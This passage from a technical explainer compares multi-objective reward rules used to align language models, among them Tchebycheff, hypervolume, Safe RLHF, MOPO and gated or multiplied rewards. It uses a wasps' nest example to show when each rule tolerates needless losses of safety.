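safety target − (margin on helpfulness) × (weight on helpfulness ÷ weight on safety)

where the margin is the distance from the best attainable score to the target. In the example, the rule accepts no waste at all if the weight on helpfulness is between 6.25% and 75%. Equal weights, for instance, have a single optimum, which gives B seven times in eight and C otherwise and scores 0.9125 on both measures. Qiu and colleagues prove that there is always a set of weights like this, which reaches every Pareto-optimal objective vector and nothing else. But a developer would need to know the front in order to know which weights belong to it.

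Tan and colleagues give an example where the objectives don't conflict. Two quantities are to be minimised, one between 3 and 4 and the other between 0 and 2, and every combination is available, so the best solution is (3, 0). With weights of 100 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the first term is always larger, because it is at least 100 × 0.1 = 10 and the second never exceeds 2.1. Every value of the second quantity is therefore equally good, including the worst value, 2.

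The choice of target matters as much as the weights. If both targets in the wasps' nest example were 1.5 instead of 1.05, some needless loss of safety would be optimal whenever helpfulness had more than about 55% of the weight, and A itself would be optimal at 75% or more. Developers rarely know the best attainable scores in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning policies under different preferences, uses a moving estimate of them. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales every score to lie between 0 and 1 and fixes the targets above 1, but it uses a smoothed version of the rule that doesn't have this weakness.

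Setting the targets exactly at the best attainable values would remove the waste with two scores and free mixing, but not with three scores. Suppose helpfulness and brevity can't add up to more than 1, while safety can take any value from 0 to 1 without affecting them. With equal weights and all targets at 1, the best policies have helpfulness and brevity of 0.5, so the largest unweighted shortfall is 0.5. Any safety score of at least 0.5 is then optimal, even though safety could be raised to 1 without lowering the other two scores.

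Qiu and colleagues say that people often consider weakly Pareto-optimal policies acceptable in practice. That may be reasonable when the neglected score is close to its best value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be. They also suggest comparing the results of different weights to rule out dominated policies, but warn that this might be numerically unstable.

### Worst-case reward

A related rule maximises the lowest score:

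min over i of Jᵢ(π)

Maximizing the lowest score is the same as Tchebycheff scalarization with equal weights and one common target, because the lowest score then has the largest shortfall. Its optima are also weakly Pareto-optimal, since any policy that is better on every score has a higher minimum.

Maximizing the worst-case reward protects against the most extreme neglect, because no score can fall below the highest minimum that any policy can reach. If a single score is lowest, no other policy can raise it without lowering another score, since that would raise the minimum, which is already as high as possible. This guarantee doesn't cover scores above the minimum or scores tied for lowest, because raising one of those can leave the minimum unchanged.

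The rule works well in the wasps' nest example, where its only optimum is the policy that scores 0.9125 on both measures, and A is among the worst policies with a minimum of 0. But suppose all the helpfulness scores were multiplied by 0.4. The highest attainable minimum would then be 0.4, the new helpfulness of both A and B. Any mixture of the two with safety of at least 0.4 would reach it, so an optimal policy could recommend petrol as often as five times in nine. Rescaling a reward model can therefore change how much needless loss of safety this rule accepts.

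We can think of both rules as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the Tchebycheff rule as

max over w of Σ wᵢλᵢ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) )

where the opponent's weights wᵢ add up to 1. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the largest weighted shortfall. When the developer's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy has full helpfulness and safety above 0.6, that shortfall is in helpfulness, so safety gets a weight of zero. The rule then accepts needless losses for the same reason that a weighted sum with a zero weight does, even though the developer gave safety a positive weight.

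The training algorithm follows this game. In each round, it increases the opponent's weight on scores with large weighted shortfalls, then finds a policy that does well under the new weights. Its output is an equal mixture of the policies from all T rounds, and the mixture's largest weighted shortfall exceeds the smallest possible one by an amount of order 1/√T. The largest weighted shortfall is the same for any safety score between 0.6 and 0.9, so this guarantee doesn't rule out a score at the low end of that range.

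Lee and colleagues instead use an opponent to choose the training weights for a single language model, which takes the desired weights in its prompt. The opponent favours weights where the model does worst. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of weights that add up to 1. A weight drawn this way has no chance of being exactly zero, so no score drops out of training entirely. The reward for each set of weights is still a weighted sum.

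Researchers who study bandits with several rewards often use another measure, the Pareto suboptimality gap. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score of a policy, would stop any Pareto-optimal policy from beating it on all of them. An equivalent formula is

max over Pareto-optimal π* of min over i of ( Jᵢ(π*) − Jᵢ(π) )

or zero if this is negative. Qiu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal. A positive gap means that some Pareto-optimal policy is better on every score, and a policy that isn't weakly Pareto-optimal always has a positive gap. All four wasps' nest responses therefore have a gap of zero. The policy that recommends petrol 99 times in 100 and otherwise refuses has a gap of 0.01, while a fair coin toss between petrol and refusal has a gap of 0.4125. An algorithm could make the gap very small while learning to recommend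 petrol almost every time.

### Adding a small sum

The simplest repair for the Tchebycheff rule is to add a small multiple of the total shortfall:

max over i of λᵢ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ) + ρ Σ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) )

where ρ is positive. All optima are now Pareto-optimal. A dominating policy can't have a larger maximum and must have a smaller total, so it always wins.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the fully helpful policies with safety from 0.6 to 0.9 no longer tie. Each 0.1 of extra safety reduces the added term by 0.1ρ, so B is best. The evolutionary algorithm MOEA/D-Gen uses the same fix. As with α-domination, too large a coefficient excludes some Pareto-optimal policies.

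The maximum still causes difficulties for gradient-based training, because its gradient follows whichever weighted shortfall is largest and jumps when a different one becomes the largest. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) compared four rules for steering a generative model towards better designs: a weighted sum, plain Tchebycheff, Tchebycheff with an added sum (coefficient 0.05), and a smoothed version. The paper guarantees improvement only for smooth objectives, but in its experiments steering improved the chosen objective under all four rules.

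### Smoothing the maximum

Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization removes the jumps. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with

μ log Σ exp( λᵢ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ) / μ )

where μ is a positive smoothing parameter. This is never smaller than the ordinary maximum and exceeds it by at most μ log m, so for small μ the two nearly agree. For large μ, the rule approaches a weighted sum.

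If every λᵢ is positive, every optimum is Pareto-optimal. Each exponential becomes smaller when its score improves, so a dominating policy has a smaller total. In the wasps' nest example, B is the only optimum for every value of μ, whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.95 and 0.05.

Qiu and colleagues show that smoothing rewards the opponent in the game for spreading the weights out. The weight on score i becomes proportional to exp( λᵢ( zᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ) / μ ), which can be tiny but is never zero. For policies that can randomise, they prove that the optima over all positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, whatever μ is. If policies can't randomise, the rule reaches every Pareto-optimal policy only when μ is small enough. A needless loss is never optimal in either case. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the rule to policies that must also satisfy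 safety constraints, and shows that it still reaches the whole front within that class.

However, the preference for the better policy can be extremely weak. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and targets of 1.05, the values of B and a policy with full helpfulness and safety 0.7 differ by about 0.0026 when μ = 0.01. When μ = 0.001, they differ by about 0.000000045, which ordinary sampling noise would easily hide. A developer who makes μ very small to imitate the maximum more closely therefore brings back most of the original problem.

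Smoothing often helps a lot in experiments. Lin and colleagues trained networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, to label objects, estimate depth and find the orientation of surfaces. Compared with using a separate network for each task, plain Tchebycheff gave results that were 5.67% worse on average, while equal weighting of the three losses gave results that were 0.88% better and the smooth version 8.54% better. Plain Tchebycheff was worse than equal weighting on all nine measures. A true Tchebycheff optimum couldn't be worse than another solution on every training objective, so slow or unstable training probably explains more of this result than the weak boundary does. When the objectives are convex, plain Tchebycheff needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the optimum, while the smooth version needs on the order of 1/ε.

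Researchers have also applied the rule to policies. *GraphAllocBench* found it the most robust of several rules on highly non-convex fronts, measured by hypervolume. Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*, combine it with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. Their algorithm, STOMP, learns from a fixed dataset and first standardises each reward by the distribution of its observed values, so a reward with a larger scale doesn't automatically dominate. When they aligned three protein language models with three laboratory datasets, STOMP reached the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings. They mention helpfulness and harmlessness as another possible use. Since they compare sets of trade-offs by hypervolume, their results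 are better evidence of how well STOMP covers the front than of whether any single policy wastes safety.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume can serve as a training objective as well as a measure of results. With two scores and a reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume of one policy is the area of a rectangle:

helpfulness × safety

A and D have an area of 0, C has 0.3 and B has 0.9. No mixture of responses has a larger area than B. If the largest possible area is positive, a policy that achieves it is Pareto-optimal, because lengthening one side of the rectangle without shortening the other would increase the area.

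For a set of policies, overlapping areas count only once, so B and C together cover 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.27 = 0.93. Adding a policy that B dominates doesn't increase this total, because its rectangle lies inside B's. But if the set contains only C, adding a policy with scores of (1, 0.5), which B dominates, increases the area by 0.35, while adding B instead would increase it by 0.63. A dominated policy can therefore increase the area as long as the search hasn't yet found a policy that dominates it.

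In a set with the largest possible hypervolume, every policy that adds to the hypervolume is Pareto-optimal, because replacing a dominated one with the policy that dominates it would increase the hypervolume. Policies that add nothing can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if policies can't be mixed and the set has room for three, A can take the third place alongside B and C.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several language-model policies together in this way, usually five, on goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The policies share most of one network, with a separate output layer for each. For two policies with scores (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the method maximises

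a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ − min(a₁, b₁) × min(a₂, b₂).

If the first policy is better on both scores, the last two terms cancel and only a₁a₂ remains. Small changes to the worse policy then don't affect the total, so training may leave that policy as it is. The scores in this method also measure how probable the policy makes the responses in a fixed dataset, with high-reward responses counting for more, rather than the policy's expected reward. A policy that is Pareto-optimal by this measure could therefore still give up safety needlessly when it writes its own responses.

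Lu and colleagues use hypervolume more indirectly. The developer chooses fixed weights, and the reward for each response is the weighted sum of its scores. After every training step, the algorithm evaluates the model on validation data and compares the result with a stored set of earlier results. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh( ΔHV )

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the new result adds to the stored set. The multiplier is 0.5 if the model has added nothing and approaches 2 if it has added a lot.

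At any given step, the multiplier is the same for every response. It changes the size of the rewards but not their order, so the best policy is still the one with the highest weighted sum. Positive weights therefore still rule out a needless loss of safety, and a zero weight on safety still allows one. The standard form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. There the multiplier has no effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards and the common factor cancels.

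They tested the method on mathematics problems with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, scoring accuracy, brevity and clarity. They compared it with fixed weights under three training algorithms and three sets of weights. In four of the nine comparisons, the method's averages over the policies on the front were better on all three measures. With GRPO and extra weight on accuracy, for example, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, the average response shrank from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity rose from 0.962 to 0.970. In the other five comparisons, at least one measure got worse. For GRPO, the cancellation makes it hard to attribute the gains to the multiplier, unless the implementation leaves out the division. The paper also has a method that uses the gradients to change the relative weights during training, which could alter the outcome in a way that a common multiplier can't.

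### What each rule accepts

The table gives the optima of each rule, assuming that training finds them and that policies may mix responses unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | Can an optimum waste safety? | In the wasps' nest example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all weights positive | No | B, C or a mixture of them |
| Weighted sum, no weight on safety | Yes, by any amount | Any mixture of A and B |
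| Tchebycheff, all weights positive | Yes, within a limit set by the weights and targets | Safety from 0.6 to 0.9 at weights 0.9 and 0.1; from 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Worst-case reward | Yes, but not below the highest attainable minimum | No waste, but safety from 0.4 to 0.9 if helpfulness scores shrink to 0.4 of their size |
| Zero Pareto suboptimality gap | Yes, by any amount | A, B, C, D and everything else on the weak boundary or the front |
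| Tchebycheff plus a small sum | No | B at weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, all weights positive | No, though the preference may be tiny | B at weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Hypervolume of one policy | No, if the best area is positive | B |
| Hypervolume of a set | Only in policies that add no area | A can join B and C if policies can't mix |
| Weighted sum with the hypervolume multiplier | Same as the weighted sum | Same as the weighted sum |

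## What changes when safety is a constraint or a threshold?

A weighted sum requires the developer to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. Many developers would rather name a minimum level of safety and then make the model as helpful as possible:

maximise J_help(π) subject to J_safe(π) ≥ τ

The developer maximises the other score while keeping the average safety score at or above τ, the lowest acceptable value. Optimisation researchers call this the ε-constraint method. With more than two scores, the developer maximises one and sets a limit on each of the others.

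### The constraint method

Every solution is weakly Pareto-optimal. This is a standard result, which De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) restate for engineers in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*. Suppose some policy were strictly better than a solution π on every score. It would be safer than π, so it would also meet the limit. Since it would also be more helpful, π wouldn't be a solution.

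A policy that dominates π without being better on every objective would also meet the limit, but it might be safer and no more helpful, and then both policies are solutions. If all solutions have the same objective vector, no policy dominates π. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025) gives the usual form of this result, which is that a unique solution is Pareto-optimal whatever the limits. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy is a solution when the limits equal its own scores, so the method can find all of them, even on a front with gaps.

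Suppose the minimum safety limit in the wasps' nest example is 0.5. The highest attainable helpfulness is 1, and any mixture of A and B reaches it. A mixture meets the limit if it gives B at least five times in nine. So every policy with helpfulness 1 and safety between 0.5 and 0.9 is optimal, including one that recommends petrol four times in nine. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) observes that, under this method, changes in a limited score make no difference while the score stays above its limit.

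The Lagrange multiplier on a constraint is the rate at which helpfulness rises as the developer relaxes the limit slightly. Lowering the safety limit from 0.5 to 0.49 doesn't raise helpfulness, which is already at its maximum, so the multiplier is zero. With the limit at 0.95, the only solution gives B and C half the time each and scores 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.95 on safety. Lowering that limit to 0.94 raises helpfulness to 0.72, so the multiplier is 0.07/0.01 = 7.

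When policies can mix freely, a solution with price λ also maximises

helpfulness + λ × safety.

If λ is positive, this is a weighted sum with positive weights, and the solution is Pareto-optimal. If λ is zero, safety has no weight. This can happen even when a developer sets a safety limit, because the limit may be easy to meet.

We can detect the wasted safety by swapping the roles of the two scores. If we hold helpfulness at 1 and maximise safety, we get 0.9, so a policy at (1, 0.5) isn't Pareto-optimal. The original method doesn't waste helpfulness here. With the safety limit at 1, the bare refusal D is acceptable, but C also meets the limit and is more helpful, so D is never a solution.

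The limit is hard to choose. A limit of 0 allows even A, and no policy meets a limit above 1. De Weer's group ran into both problems when designing structures, but they never found a solution that was only weakly optimal, which they attributed to numerical reasons. Exact ties are probably rare in quantities like volume and stress, but they are more likely when a grader gives its top score to many different responses.

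### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the constraint method to a language model. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Crowdworkers label each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They also rank responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The researchers train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings.
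3. They train a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. A higher cost means more harm, and the labels fix the zero point, so unsafe responses should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.
4. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. A moving average of their costs estimates how far the policy is from the limit.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, adjusts the policy to increase (R − λC) / (1 + λ).
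6. The multiplier λ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. Steps 4 to 6 then repeat.

The update in step 6 is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · ( average cost − limit )

where α is a step size. There is also a KL penalty, half of it charged to the reward and half to the cost, so its strength stays the same as λ changes.

The incentive to be safer than the limit fades in step 6. Suppose λ starts at 1, which gives reward and cost equal weight, and the average cost stays one point below the limit. With α = 0.04, the value Dai's group used in their second and third rounds of training, λ falls to about 0.2 after 100 updates and 0.024 after 1,000, when the cost has only 2.4% of the weight. λ never reaches zero, because the formula updates its logarithm, so the spray always keeps some advantage over petrol.

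Other versions remove the advantage altogether. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard update, which moves λ itself in proportion to the violation and stops it at zero. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty and maximise

average reward − λ · max( average cost − limit, 0 ).

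A large enough λ provably keeps any violation below a chosen size. But the safety part of the gradient is exactly zero whenever the average cost is below the limit.

### Why developers want the incentive to stop

Dai and colleagues built this in deliberately. They want a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", and warn against over-optimising for harmlessness because a refusal can be safe but useless. Yuan and colleagues likewise say that pushing too hard for harmlessness leads to over-refusal. In the wasps' nest example, moving from B to C gains 0.1 in safety but loses 0.7 in helpfulness, which would leave many users worse off.

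This is a good reason to stop at B, but not before it, because moving from A to B loses no helpfulness. A limit of 0.5 prevents a gain in safety that would sacrifice a lot of helpfulness, but it also ignores the gain from A to B. A limit of 0.9 would do better, but the developer would have to know that B exists.

A stricter limit leaves less room to give up safety for no gain. Dai's group required an average cost of at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the next two. Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The group reports that by the third round the model was already safe enough that training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it.

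### Limits on averages and on single responses

Dai and colleagues first required every response to meet their safety constraint, then limited only the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem safety compensation. If one response has a cost of −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

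One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer. The paper's method, RePO, penalises the positive part of each response's cost, so a very safe response can't offset a dangerous one. With this penalty, the number of unsafe responses fell.

Requiring every response to score at least 0.5 for safety would rule out the petrol response in the wasps' nest example. But suppose we add a response G that gives the spray instructions, leaves out the protective clothing, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. G meets the requirement and ties with B. A minimum score for each response therefore limits how unsafe any single response can be, but differences in safety among the responses that pass have no effect.

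The safety limit also depends heavily on where the cost model puts zero. Pandit's group argues that training on rankings can push a safe response above zero merely because another response was safer. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, the Safe RLHF cost model gave a cost of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith or wait. An error like this creates pressure to refuse where the limit was supposed to remove it.

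Later work has mostly tried to ensure that the model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that it will, and adds a constraint that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. Neither change by itself rewards safety beyond the limit.

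### MOPO

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, a method that sets a lower limit on every objective except a primary one. MOPO learns directly from pairwise preferences, without reward models. The score on each objective is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy. MOPO maximises the primary score minus a KL penalty, and each limit has a multiplier that rises when the policy does badly on that objective and falls when it does well.

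The KL penalty makes the solution unique, but this guarantees Pareto optimality only for a primary objective that includes the penalty, not for the scores alone. Suppose helpfulness is primary, the safety score must be at least 0.5, and the reference model recommends petrol once for every three times it recommends the spray. The two responses are equally helpful, so training with a KL penalty keeps them in the same proportion. If the penalty is weak, the result is close to (1, 0.675). This unique solution meets the safety limit but still recommends petrol about a quarter of the time.

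Agnihotri's group argue that the solution is Pareto-optimal if the limits meet a certain condition. In our example, for a starting policy with safety 0.5, the condition requires a limit of at least 0.9, which is exactly the safety of B. However, their proof compares only the scores and ignores the KL penalty. They also call the condition too conservative and demanding for practical use, since it requires knowing the Pareto front.

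In practice, MOPO regularly resets its limits to a fraction of the previous policy's scores and makes that policy the new reference. If the fraction is 0.9 and the previous safety score was 0.8, the new limit is 0.72. This avoids a search for good limits but lets them drift downwards. If the policy falls to its limit each time, each new limit is 10% lower than the last. MOPO applies the limits to pessimistic estimates of the scores, which leaves some margin for errors in the data.

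The researchers tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. With three objectives, it scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. It beat three of the four other multi-objective methods on all three scores. The fourth, Rewards-in-Context, scored slightly higher for harmlessness, at 0.20, but only 0.18 for helpfulness and 0.07 for humour. So MOPO can produce good trade-offs on a small model, although these comparisons don't rule out a better policy.

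### Gated rewards

A gate uses one score to decide whether another counts. In *Llama 2*, the reward for the PPO stage is:

- the safety score alone, if developers have tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses or the response's safety score is below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score alone, otherwise.

Meta then transforms and rescales the result, and subtracts a KL penalty. The table shows the result of the basic rule for each of the wasps' nest responses. It also shows the product of each response's two scores, which is how OpenAI combines scores for GPT-5.

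| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Gate, ordinary prompt | Gate, tagged prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, petrol | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, spray with precautions | 1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G, spray without protective clothing | 1, 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C, cautious and partial | 0.3, 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D, bare refusal | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate allows both kinds of waste, but on different prompts. B and G tie on an ordinary prompt, so the reward doesn't penalize the missing protective clothing. C and D tie on a tagged prompt, so it doesn't penalize a needless refusal.

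The cut-off of 0.15 is also low. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response above the cut-off is scored on helpfulness alone.

The gate can give a higher reward to a response that is worse on both helpfulness and safety. On an ordinary prompt, a response with helpfulness 0.05 and safety 0.14 fails the gate, so it earns its safety score of 0.14. A response with helpfulness 0.10 and safety 0.16 passes and earns only its helpfulness score of 0.10. If these were the only two responses available, the policy with the highest reward wouldn't even be weakly Pareto-optimal. This reversal requires a response with helpfulness below 0.15, so it matters mainly when the model can't give a very helpful response. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every response that fails the gate would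 prevent it.

### Multiplied rewards

For GPT-5's safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores of each response. The hypervolume of a single policy uses the same formula, but with the policy's average scores. The per-response product separates B from G and C from D.

The ties occur at zero, where A and D earn the same reward. If a user asks for something the model can't safely provide, and every response is either completely unsafe or completely unhelpful, then the product is zero for every response and the reward doesn't favor refusing. OpenAI's broader definition of helpfulness avoids this tie, because a constructive refusal scores above zero and so beats a completely unsafe answer.

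The safety score also has its own threshold. Every response that fully complies with the content policy scores 1, so compliant responses are ranked only by helpfulness. Two equally helpful, compliant responses tie even if one is safer in a way the policy doesn't cover.

Because the scores are multiplied before averaging, the policy that maximizes the reward can fail the Pareto test. Suppose the available responses score (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third has the highest product, 0.25, but a coin toss between the other two averages (0.55, 0.55), which is better on both scores. Many developers would still prefer the consistent response to a policy that is dangerous half the time. In this case, the problem is that the test compares averages, not that the reward is wrong.

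OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models otherwise trained the same way. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training also changed the example responses the model learned from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

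### A small safety weight above the limit

An optimiser can break the ties in two stages, as *A multi-objective mixed integer linear programming model for supply chain planning* (2024) does to avoid solutions that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. In our example, the first stage would find the highest helpfulness among policies that meet the limit, and the second would find the safest policy with that helpfulness, which is B.

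For gradient-based training, it is simpler to keep the limit and add a small positive weight on safety:

maximise J_help(π) + δ · J_safe(π) subject to J_safe(π) ≥ τ

Every solution is now Pareto-optimal, as with a weighted sum, because any policy that dominated a solution would also meet the limit. In Safe RLHF, a developer could get much the same effect by keeping λ at or above δ. In the Llama 2 gate, adding 0.01 times the score that the gate ignores would rank B above G on ordinary prompts and C above D on tagged ones.

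The extra weight on safety doesn't have to bring back unnecessary refusals. With δ = 0.01, training gives up a unit of helpfulness only if it gains at least 100 units of safety. In the wasps' nest example with a limit of 0.5, B is the only solution for any δ between 0 and 7.

As with a weighted sum, a very small weight may make little difference in practice. With δ = 0.01, B's total is only 0.004 higher than that of the policy at (1, 0.5). With δ = 1, the gap is 0.4, and B still beats the cautious response C by 1.9 to 1.3. On other prompts, the same δ might give a refusal the highest total, so the developer has to test how large δ can be.

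## How does a needless loss of safety differ from a very steep trade?

A positive weight on safety rules out policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, but the best policy can still be very unsafe. Suppose the assistant in the wasps' nest example has one more response, E, which gives the petrol instructions along with a shopping list. (This E replaces the earlier one.) The list raises its helpfulness score to 1.02, while its safety score is 0.

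E is Pareto-optimal, because no other response or mixture is as helpful. Choosing it over B gives up 0.9 of safety for 0.02 of helpfulness, an exchange rate of 45 units of safety for each unit of helpfulness. With weights w_h on helpfulness and w_s on safety, a weighted sum prefers E to B only if

1.02 w_h > w_h + 0.9 w_s, that is, w_h > 45 w_s.

Helpfulness then has more than 97.8% of the total weight.

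Adding E also makes A fail even the weak test, because a policy that gives B half the time and E the other half scores (1.01, 0.45), which beats A on both scores. E passes the strict test, even though it is exactly as dangerous as A.

The small corrections that broke ties earlier don't remove E either. Under α-domination with α = 0.01, E's adjusted helpfulness is 1.02 and B's is 1.009, so E is eliminated only when α exceeds 1/45. If the developer requires an average safety of 0.5 and adds a safety weight of 0.01, the best policy gives E 4/9 of the time and B the rest. Without E, the same weight made B the only solution.

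We can reject A without weighing helpfulness against safety, because B is just as helpful and much safer. Rejecting E requires judging that 0.02 of helpfulness is worth less than 0.9 of safety. Most people would readily make that judgement, but the 0.02 is an average. It might mean that every answer is slightly less tidy, or that one user in fifty gets no help at all.

### Proper efficiency

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proposed a standard that excludes some steep trades. The work began as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation and became a journal article in 1968. A Pareto-optimal policy π is properly efficient if there is a finite number M with the following property. Whenever another policy π′ is better on some objective i, it is worse on some objective j, and

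( Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ) / ( Jⱼ(π) − Jⱼ(π′) ) ≤ M.

The same limit M has to apply to every alternative. The alternatives to E gain at most 45 units of safety for each unit of helpfulness lost, so E is properly efficient with M = 45.

A point fails the standard if the ratio can grow without limit. In Geoffrion's example, moving a distance x from the point gains x² on one objective and loses x³ on the other. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which is 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, so no M is large enough. Geoffrion argues that such a point seems undesirable to anyone who still wants more of the first objective.

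This can't happen when policies freely mix a finite set of responses. Average scores are then linear in the probabilities, and *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that in linear problems every Pareto-optimal solution is properly efficient. But if E's advantage in helpfulness were a millionth, its exchange rate would be 900,000, which is still finite. Proper efficiency therefore gives a developer very little protection unless M is also small.

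Positive weights put a number on M. Suppose π maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, and π′ is safer but less helpful. Since π has the higher total,

w_s × (safety gained by moving to π′) ≤ w_h × (helpfulness lost),

and so

safety gained ÷ helpfulness lost ≤ w_h / w_s.

With 90% of the weight on helpfulness and 10% on safety, no alternative gains more than nine units of safety per unit of helpfulness lost. A developer who won't accept a rate above 20 to 1 needs to give safety at least 1/21 of the weight, or about 4.8%.

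For p objectives, Geoffrion's bound is p − 1 times the largest ratio between two weights. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness, 0.3 on brevity and 0.1 on safety, the bound is 2 × 6 = 12. The same argument gives a tighter bound of nine for gains in safety alone, because the other weights add up to nine times the safety weight. If an alternative gained more than nine times as much safety as it lost on either of the other scores, its weighted gain would exceed its weighted losses. A 10% weight on safety therefore limits the rate to nine however many other objectives there are, but the limit applies only to the objective that loses most.

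Geoffrion also proves a converse. If the objectives are concave and the set is convex, every properly efficient point maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. Improperly efficient points are usually limits of properly efficient ones, and a developer can approach them by shrinking a weight towards zero.

Real training runs stop near an optimum rather than exactly at it. *On a Practical Notion of Geoffrion Proper Optimality in Multicriteria Optimization* (Shukla, Dutta and colleagues, 2016) shows that approximately proper solutions can converge to one with unbounded trade-offs, and proposes a restricted definition that alleviates the problem. When a run maximizing a weighted sum stops within ε of the best total, the limit on how much safety another policy could gain rises by ε / w_s, so the run can leave a needless safety loss of up to that amount.

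### Very steep fronts in evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms treat ties and steep trades much alike. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers consider the weak boundary similar to the edge of an extremely convex front, one with good compromises in the middle and very steep ends. Wang and colleagues, whose tests showed that four of five remedies for dominance-resistant solutions lose those ends, used two problems with steep fronts. The first is to minimise

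(0.5 − x₁ + x₂)⁴ and (0.5 + x₁ − x₂)⁴

with both variables between 0 and 0.5. Only the difference x₁ − x₂ matters. Raising it lowers the first quantity and raises the second, so every candidate is Pareto-optimal, and there are no resistant solutions to remove.

At one end of the front, the values are (0, 1). A short way along, they are (0.0001, 0.656), so the second quantity has improved by 0.344 and the first has worsened by 0.0001, a gain about 3,400 times the loss. This ratio grows without limit closer to the end, so the two ends, though Pareto-optimal, are not properly efficient.

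ε-MOEA, one of the four algorithms that lost the ends, subtracts 0.06 from each of a solution's values before comparing it with another solution. A compromise at (0.041, 0.092) then counts as better than the end at (0, 1) on both quantities, so the algorithm discards the end. The fifth algorithm, SMS-EMOA, selects solutions by how much hypervolume they add, and it kept the ends.

The group's second problem combines a steep front with weak boundaries, so an algorithm has to keep the ends of the front while removing the resistant solutions. With three objectives, the average hypervolume was 0.006 for NSGA-II, which has no remedy for resistant solutions, and between 1.05 and 1.12 for the other five algorithms. Algorithms can score this closely and still find different solutions, because the ends of a steep front add little volume. In typical runs, an NSGA-II variant that mixes each objective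 with the average removed all the resistant solutions, but almost all the solutions it kept were near the centre. MOEA/D-Gen covered the front well but kept several resistant solutions. SMS-EMOA came closest to covering the whole front, though it too missed many solutions near the edge.

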